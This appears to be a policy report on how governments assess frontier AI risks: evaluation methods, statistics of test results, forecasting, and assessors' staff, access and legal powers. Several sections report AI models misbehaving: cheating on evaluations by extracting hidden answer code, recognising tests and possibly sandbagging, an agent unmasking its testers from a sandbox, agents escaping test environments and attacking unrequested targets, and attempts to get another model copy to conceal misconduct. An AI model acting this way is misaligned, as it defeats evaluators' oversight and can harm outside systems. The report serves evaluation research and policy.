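3. Without them, there is a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion.
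4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of tests.
5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

One of Karnofsky's six candidates is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws. Ransomware attacks on small firms would not be enough to justify it under the third test, since they are many separate crimes and even $1.75 billion a year is well below the threshold. A flaw in software that much of the economy relies on might be enough. The third test also depends on how society would adapt. Karnofsky expects banks, for example, to respond to early cases of AI fraud by improving detection before the losses became very large.

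For the fourth test, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. In one, the AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators would normally use cheaper tests of skills that the task requires, because a model that fails those would almost certainly fail the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval may not be dangerous in the real world, but no harder test is available to settle the matter, so Karnofsky would treat the model as potentially dangerous. AISI was in much the same position when the Astra models solved its hardest cyber test.

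Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and acknowledges that none of the six candidates had an in-depth public risk analysis behind it. The dollar figures are also judgements about which catastrophes justify costly safeguards. Experts can't decide that alone, and Karnofsky wants the public to have a say.

### Should every test rest on a risk model?

The Network's members left this question open. AISI summarised the argument in favour, which is that a good risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, so the result is about more than an abstract capability. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that a risk model can show how several capabilities combine and where one more test would most reduce uncertainty. The flaw-finding example supports this, since a high score for finding flaws means little until someone has examined the other eight steps of the attack.

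The argument against is partly that some evaluations don't measure risk at all. Risk models also cover only the harms somebody has thought of. Murray and colleagues say theirs cannot deal with entirely new kinds of attack, and they do not claim the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. That gap is large, since the 272 experts who rated 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put inequality and unemployment among the five with a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even after pragmatic countermeasures. Anterola and colleagues don't specify a path to harm for AI that automates AI research, because it could make many risks worse at once. They would set the threshold by whether a model makes AI progress faster than the previous trend.

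What has to be known probably depends on what the test is for. If a result will impose a duty on a developer, the test needs a risk model, because without one nobody can tell whether a cheaper safeguard would prevent the harm just as well. Tests that only track what AI can do don't need a risk model, and national institutes have good reason to keep running them, because a capability that no risk model includes is most likely to show up first in those tests.

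## What can tests, trials and forecasts show?

Tests can show that an AI system can do something under stated conditions. They are much worse at showing that it cannot, which a government may also need to know, for example before it lets a model go on sale without a safeguard. Trials with human users come closer to measuring harm, but they take months and the models change in the meantime. Forecasts are the main evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, but forecasters have often underestimated the pace of progress.

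### How to run a sound test

The Network's members agreed a set of instructions for independent evaluators in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It deals with automated evaluations, in which a computer marks the answers, often using a second AI model as the marker. An institute that wanted to know whether a new model can find flaws in web software, as in the ransomware example, would go through roughly these steps:

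1. Objective. The institute decides why it is testing. Comparing the model with last year's calls for different questions from judging whether criminals could misuse it.

2. Construct. It defines the exact ability it wants to measure. "Finding flaws" could mean spotting known ones or discovering new ones, and writing the code to exploit a flaw is another skill again, so the institute should measure each separately. If it borrows an existing benchmark, it checks that the questions fit this definition, that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, and that the best models don't already get nearly everything right.

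3. Protocol. It fixes the procedure, including the prompts, the number of attempts and the marking scheme. The marking must be the same for every model. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a model can fail simply because a prompt doesn't suit it.

4. Elicitation. It tunes the prompts and settings on different questions from the ones behind the final score, or it will partly measure its own luck in choosing prompts. As a starting point, the Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final run and using most of the rest for tuning.

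5. Quality checks. It begins with small runs, keeps full logs and reads transcripts, especially of failures, in case the model misread the instructions, refused to answer or cheated. It also compares the automatic marks with human marks on a sample.

Setting questions aside for the final run makes the final score less precise, because it is based on fewer questions. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the institute keeps 25 for the final run, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A ten-point gain over an older model could easily be due to chance.

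The Network chose automated evaluations because new evaluators are likely to start with them, but this left out most of the evidence needed to make a commitment. The document doesn't cover agents doing long tasks, attempts to break through safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or trials with human users. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

The Network also warns that evaluators who automate their marking may drift towards measuring whatever a computer can mark. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, has started to add tasks that need judgement. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on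 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Long tasks

Benchmark questions mostly test one skill at a time, while an attack on a company may need dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether models can manage the whole sequence. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

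AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. If both versions of Mythos had a true rate of 45%, their results would differ by at least three successes about one time in four by chance alone. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial equipment, are better evidence that it had improved. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version couldn't complete it.

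AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

METR summarises performance on long tasks in a single figure, the 50% time horizon. It times human experts on many tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon means the model has an even chance at a task that would take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself takes. AISI does the same for cyber tasks but uses an 80% success rate, which gives much shorter horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon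 on the AISI measure was 16 minutes.

Evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to test the latest models. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that were too hard for them. AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos completed all six every time.

Cheating can distort the figure even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

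| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

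How an assessor should score cheating depends on the risk being assessed. If the question is whether a model can do honest research, cheating should count as failure, although the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. If the concern is that a model could break into computer systems, one that extracts hidden code from the test environment has shown something close to the dangerous capability, and counting that as a failure would be misleading.

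METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That was reasonable, but the trend is poor evidence for this purpose, because an assessor who relies on it will miss the first model that departs from it.

### Why is it harder to show that a model can't do something?

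One verified success proves that a model can do a task. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, too small a budget or bad luck.

Bad luck is the easiest of these to calculate. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is 26%. So after ten straight failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than 26%. To claim with the same confidence that the rate is under 5%, the evaluator needs 59 straight failures, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05, and to claim that it is under 1%, 299. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each run of The Last Ones, so 59 runs could use 5.9 billion.

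Even a very low success rate may not be reassuring. The ten gangs in the ransomware model together make about 2,000 attempts a year, so a 1% success rate would still give them 20 successes a year. How low a rate the evaluator needs to establish therefore depends on how many attempts attackers can make and how much harm each success would do.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. If they all use the same bad prompt or lack the same tool, 59 failures may be little more informative than one. AISI cautioned in April, for example, that Mythos's failure on Cooling Tower didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, AISI had reported that the newer version could complete the whole attack, so a legislator who had taken the first result as proof of inability would have been wrong within weeks.

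Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. Mythos was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones. When AISI estimates time horizons, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that results with this cap understate what the models can do. The estimates are useful for comparing models over time, but they aren't upper limits on capability.

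### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises when someone is testing it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

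A model that recognises a test and passes it without cheating still proves it has the capability. But if it fails, it may have been holding back. More runs won't settle this, because a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it every time. The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model that behaves well only when observed would pass all of them.

The Network advises evaluators to report whenever a model mentions that it is being tested. A model may also notice without saying so, and researchers don't yet have an established way to measure unspoken awareness. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which helps as long as the notes reflect what the model is doing. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided training the model on those notes, because such training could teach it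 to hide its intentions. It was also somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule this out with pre-release tests alone.

A negative result is more credible if the model also fails much easier tasks that the dangerous one requires, even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its abilities. A model that can't scout a network is unlikely to have a hidden ability to take it over. But if a model completes 31 of the 32 steps in a takeover and then stops, evaluators should assume that it could finish.

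### Keeping the test contained

In several tests in 2026, AI agents reached real systems outside the test environment, so containment has to be part of a test's design. The risk is greatest in hacking tests, because evaluators give the model tools, switch off its safeguards and tell it to break into systems. Before such a test starts, evaluators need to decide which systems the agent can reach, who will monitor it and who can stop the run.

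Containment also makes the results more trustworthy. The Network advises evaluators to disable internet access unless the test needs it, partly because models have looked up benchmark answers online. But a sealed environment is less realistic and may give the model more clues that it is being tested. Evaluators may have to accept some loss of realism, because a model that escapes a more realistic test could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

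### Experts and beginners

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack an AI system to find weaknesses, for example by trying to get round its safeguards. If they find a method that works, the developer knows the safeguard can be bypassed. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends on who they were and how long they tried. The 59-run calculation doesn't apply, because the methods they thought of are not a random sample of those that attackers will use.

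Red-teaming also doesn't show how much the system would help an ordinary user. Measuring that requires a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest public trial of how AI affects beginners in this kind of biology.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no teacher or written protocol. Of these people, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

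Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

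The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make this work easy for beginners. It also probably rules out a very large effect on a typical task, such as a tenfold increase in success. But it doesn't show that AI was no help, because so few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed a real doubling of the success rate.

The result also shows that models can score well on benchmarks without giving much practical help. The best models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, yet they often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. The models' mistakes could disappear with the next release, so a trial of mid-2025 models can't rule out risks from the models of late 2026. People may also have become better at using them.

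### Real incidents

Incidents are evidence about real systems, so nobody has to guess how a simulation compares with a real company. The Hugging Face breach proved that AI agents could break into at least one company. It also showed that they would attack a target nobody had asked them to attack, which capability tests don't measure.

But it is hard to tell from incidents alone how common a problem is. Investigators usually don't know how many attempts failed or went unnoticed, and reports can increase just because monitoring has improved. METR saw OpenAI's extensive monitoring and willingness to share the incidents it found as good signs about the company's safety practices, even though those incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal misconduct.

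Incident records are much better at proving that a danger exists than at showing that it is rare, because a lack of reports means little where nobody is collecting them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How fast is the trend?

Several groups have estimated the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The last column below shows the factor by which task length would grow over an 18-month rule-making at each rate, calculated as 2^(18 / doubling time in months).

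| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 5-fold |
| METR's older estimate | 7 months | 6-fold |
| Cyber tasks, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14-fold |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, without Mythos | 4.2 months | 20-fold |
| The same, with Mythos | 4 months | 23-fold |

AISI calculated the last two figures from METR's results. It also found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were well above its own February trend, but it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. *METR Time Horizons*, a separate analysis from 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can no longer increase that share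 so quickly.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding is a bigger problem for trends that include older models than for comparisons between recent ones.

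A more basic objection, from the writer Ramez Naam, is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest much shorter horizons on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, he writes, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same quality. Still, his evidence is a good reason not to assume that a 23-fold increase on benchmarks would mean an equal increase in what AI can do in a company.

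The trend could also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The size of the gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that assessors shouldn't use individual productivity to estimate a company's overall progress.

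Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how large the speedup was, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A government could treat METR's finding as a reason to investigate further, but it would be weak support for a costly rule.

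### How good are the forecasters?

Expert panels have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Individuals and institutions have made the same mistake. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions for the year. About a month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. AISI was also too conservative about Zero Energy.

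Moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake. Panels may have expected too little progress on benchmarks, while people who extrapolate from benchmarks may expect too much progress on real work. Both errors are likely if developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can mark, because those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark.

Some recent forecasts are alarming. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, saying that an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) seems likely in 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government within six months. The magazine calls Christiano's view an outlier and notes that most people in AI safety expect such extreme risks to be a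 few years away. The AI safety community is small, and if its members read the same reports and talk to one another, ten similar forecasts from them are weaker evidence than ten made independently.

Forecasts can help a government decide when to start work, though they can't establish that a particular model is dangerous. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 10 hours, and a legislature wants a safeguard in place before the horizon reaches 40 hours. That is two doublings, which would take 14 months at the 7-month rate and 8 months at the 4-month rate. A law that takes 18 months would be late in either case. The legislature can therefore begin without settling which estimate is right, though it will need some protection in the meantime.

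The choice of estimate matters more if the legislature wants to know which models its law will cover on the first day. After 18 months, the horizon would be about 60 hours at the slower rate and about 230 hours at the faster one.

The legislature would also have to decide how to score cheating. METR calculated both 11.3 hours and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was scored. Those figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the faster rate. If the threshold were 40 hours, the scoring method would determine whether the model crossed it.

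## What staff, powers and access does a national assessor need?

More governments now want their own assessors because developers, who run their own tests, also have a product to sell. A national assessor needs specialists who can choose and run difficult tests, decide how to score cheating and tell ministers what the results mean. It also needs access to models without their safeguards, and some assurance that the access will last. The UK's AISI has the specialists and usually gets the access, but in September 2026 it could not test at least one leading model before release and had no legal power to require access.

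### Five assessors compared

| Assessor | Main work | Money or staff | Can it demand a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models, research on safeguards | About £66m a year, over 100 technical staff (2025) | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security testing, voluntary standards | Up to $10m from Congress (2024) | No |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes, since August 2026 |
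| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research on AI risks | C$50m over five years (from 2024) | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research and testing methods | S$50m for the university centre that hosts it (2022) | No |

These figures come from different years, so they support only a rough comparison. AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In October the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget about 60% above the 2025 level.

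An assessor needs money mainly to hire people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and credit the institute with recruiting top talent into government for less than companies pay. An assessor also needs expertise beyond engineering. The ransomware model, for example, also required people who knew the gangs, the victims' networks and the cost of an attack.

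Many of those people work for security agencies. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argues that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only government institutions hold. In the UK, AISI has close links with the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, turned the Zero Energy result into advice for businesses. In the spring, the government used AISI's test of Mythos to warn company bosses in the *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The European Commission has no intelligence service of its own, so the AI Office would have to get much of this expertise from member states.

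Close ties to a government can also make other countries doubt an assessor's neutrality. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the center will use the Network both to promote sound measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests". A foreign government could still trust the center's measurements, but it would want to see the methods behind them.

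### Levels of access

What an assessor can conclude depends on how much of the system the developer lets it see.

| Access | What the assessor can judge | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without them |
| Downloaded weights of an open model | What the model can do, including after retraining | What the developer's unreleased models can do |
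| Early access, safeguards on | The same as the public interface, but in time to fix problems | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Early access, safeguards off | Which dangerous tasks the model can complete | How many attackers would get that help in practice |
| The model's working notes and full logs | Whether it cheated or wrote that it had recognised a test | Whether the notes reflect everything it was doing |
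| Internal documents and staff | Security, training methods, plans for the next model | Whatever the company withholds |

An assessor of the flaw-finding system in the ransomware example would need access to it both with and without its safeguards. Tests without them would establish whether the system can find the flaws, and tests with them would indicate how many gangs could get it to help. If the assessor had only the public version and it refused every request, the assessor couldn't tell whether the system was harmless or was dangerous but had good safeguards. The difference would matter as soon as somebody found a way round the safeguards.

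Early access gives a government time to prepare, though the public may not benefit until later. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the model had already been on sale for two weeks when AISI published the result and the National Cyber Security Centre told firms to reassess their defences. A pre-release version can also differ from the one the developer sells, so the assessor needs to know what changed.

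*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists useful information that a developer could give governments before it starts training a model. The training dates would let an institute reserve staff for the tests. A description of the data would help it judge specific dangers, since a model trained on biological sequences may have skills relevant to weapons. Details of the data centre and its security would help the authorities protect the model's weights from theft.

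Belfield also suggests checking the developer's claims against one another. The computing power, length of training and amount of data should be roughly in proportion to the capability the company expects. If a company planned an unusually large training run but predicted a modest model, the assessor would have reason to ask why. Companies already hold this information, so Belfield expects the extra work to be small compared with the cost of training. Companies have a stronger objection that rivals could infer release dates and costs, which is a reason to tell governments in confidence instead of publishing everything.

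Documents are most valuable for questions that no test of a finished model can answer, such as whether someone could steal it or whether the developer is already training a more capable one. They don't replace tests, because a developer can be mistaken about its own model. Staff interviews serve the same purpose as documents, and a few developers have now agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company.

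### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

An assessor can get extensive access without legal powers. OpenAI, for example, let AISI test its models with the safeguards off. A voluntary agreement can start quickly, and its terms can change when a new kind of test becomes necessary. A company may also be more open with researchers who can't fine it. But the company can stop cooperating, and it is most tempted to when it expects a bad result.

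The EU has taken the other route. Its AI Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Under Articles 90 to 93, a case could develop as follows:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a serious risk, or the office notices a problem itself.
2. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
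3. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk on the scale of the whole EU, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint outside experts and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.
4. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

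A developer that refuses access risks a fine under the Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

Even so, the Act doesn't require the Commission to test each new model before it goes on sale. A developer could also supply only what the law demands and argue about what counts as adequate access. The AI Office will probably need developers' cooperation to run the best tests, and legal powers to use when they don't cooperate.

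Legislators in Illinois and California have considered compulsory audits by outside firms. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year. SB 53, which became law in 2025, instead makes large developers disclose how they use outside assessors. Audits are mainly useful for checking whether a company has done what its safety policy promises. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed its own testing procedure without learning whether the model can take over a company network, so a government that wants to know what a model can do still has to get someone to test it. Audits also need rules on who chooses and pays the auditor, because a firm that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

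### The UK loses access, then regains it

AISI's position looked strong in May 2026, when Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let it and its US counterpart test their models before release (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

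On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

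Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless US agencies had always finished testing before that access began.

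The Telegraph reported that the US had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

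Seventeen days is a short time even in this field. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by only about 10% in seventeen days. Losing the warning before a release is more serious. Once a model is on public sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on, and attackers can use it too. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because it never went on general sale.

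The American official's reason made sense for the United States, because a government that learns of a dangerous hacking capability will want to repair its own systems before telling others. But the same reasoning gives every other country an interest in early access, and the country where the developer is based can decide who gets access first.

AISI's agreements were with companies, so they offered no protection against a request from the companies' own government. A UK law compelling developers to provide models would have helped only in part. It could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. The EU's powers apparently have the same gap, since its rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer puts a model on the EU market. If the White House turned its request into an order, a company would have to break one country's law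 or leave the other's market. The US government had already gone further than a request earlier in 2026, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, NDTV Profit reported.

The voluntary commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit don't close the gap either. Belfield explains that sixteen companies promised to give trusted actors, including "their respective home governments", information that is too sensitive to publish. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that means the US government.

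Diplomacy worked this time. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and he credited a summit with King Charles III. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), he argued for building more of the technology at home, which would give the UK models that no foreign government could withhold. But *Budget Bytes*, by the industry group techUK, describes the money for British AI companies as modest by global standards. That funding won't soon produce a rival to Mythos, and testing a weaker British model would reveal little about a stronger American one.

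A cheaper safeguard against losing access to closed models is to keep testing open-weight models, which requires nobody's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, that lag means open-weight models can handle tasks between 30% and 50% as long as the best closed models can. An assessor without access to closed models would still know roughly what publicly available models can do, but it would learn of new capabilities months late.

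### Should the tester also be the regulator?

A body that both tests and regulates understands the evidence first-hand, and developers can't turn it away because it has legal powers. The EU has chosen this arrangement, although its scientific panel gives it an outside source of warnings.

One objection to having a regulator do the assessing is that developers will consult lawyers before they show a weakness to somebody who can fine them for it. A regulator may also favour simple tests that will stand up in court over harder ones that reveal more. Once it has approved a model, it also has a reason to play down evidence that the model is dangerous, because that evidence suggests the approval was a mistake.

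The UK separates assessment from regulation. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. She replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This works for a medical device or a lending tool, but less well for a general model that can break into networks, because no regulator supervises criminals' use of it.

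A country can give a tester legal powers without making it the regulator, as the US does in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence about a crash, but it can only recommend changes, and a separate agency writes and enforces the rules. An AI assessor could have a legal right to test models but no power to fine developers or approve models. Developers would still be wary because the findings could reach the regulator, but the assessor would have no earlier regulatory decisions of its own to defend. This seems a better design for most countries than either AISI's or the AI Office's, provided the regulator has enough technical staff to understand the assessor's findings.

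Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, partly by spreading its open-source testing software, Inspect. Common software would make results easier to compare. But if ministers also judged AISI by those firms' growth, AISI could find it awkward to say that their tests were poor. The new National AI Biosecurity Initiative faces a similar problem. techUK reports that the initiative will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If it ever has to judge those companies' models, it will depend on them for resources that could be worth more than its public funding.

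### Advice that depends on political favour

The Office of Technology Assessment gave the US Congress independent technical advice from 1972 to 1995. To protect it from party politics, its founders divided its board of six senators and six representatives equally between the parties. Its reports set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. By the 1990s it had around 140 permanent staff and a budget of a little over $20 million a year, and had published some 750 reports.

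None of this protected the Office of Technology Assessment from its critics. Some Republicans had resented its work since the 1980s, when it questioned whether President Reagan's planned missile defence could protect the population. Other critics complained that its studies took too long to be useful to legislators facing a vote. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they stopped funding the office as part of cutting Congress's own spending. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists in law.

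Balanced membership and careful wording can make a body's advice more credible, but they don't protect it when the people it advises must approve its funding every year. One case can't prove which protection would have worked. Multi-year funding would at least have made the office harder to close in a single budget. A duty that others relied on, such as producing an assessment required before a law could take effect, would have given more people a reason to defend the office.

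Today's national AI institutes are more exposed politically than the office was, because most of them belong to the executive and have no law establishing them. The US center began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a new mandate in June 2025. The UK's AISI is in favour now. At the end of November its directors warned in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A prime minister who disliked such a message could ignore the next letter or cut the institute's budget.

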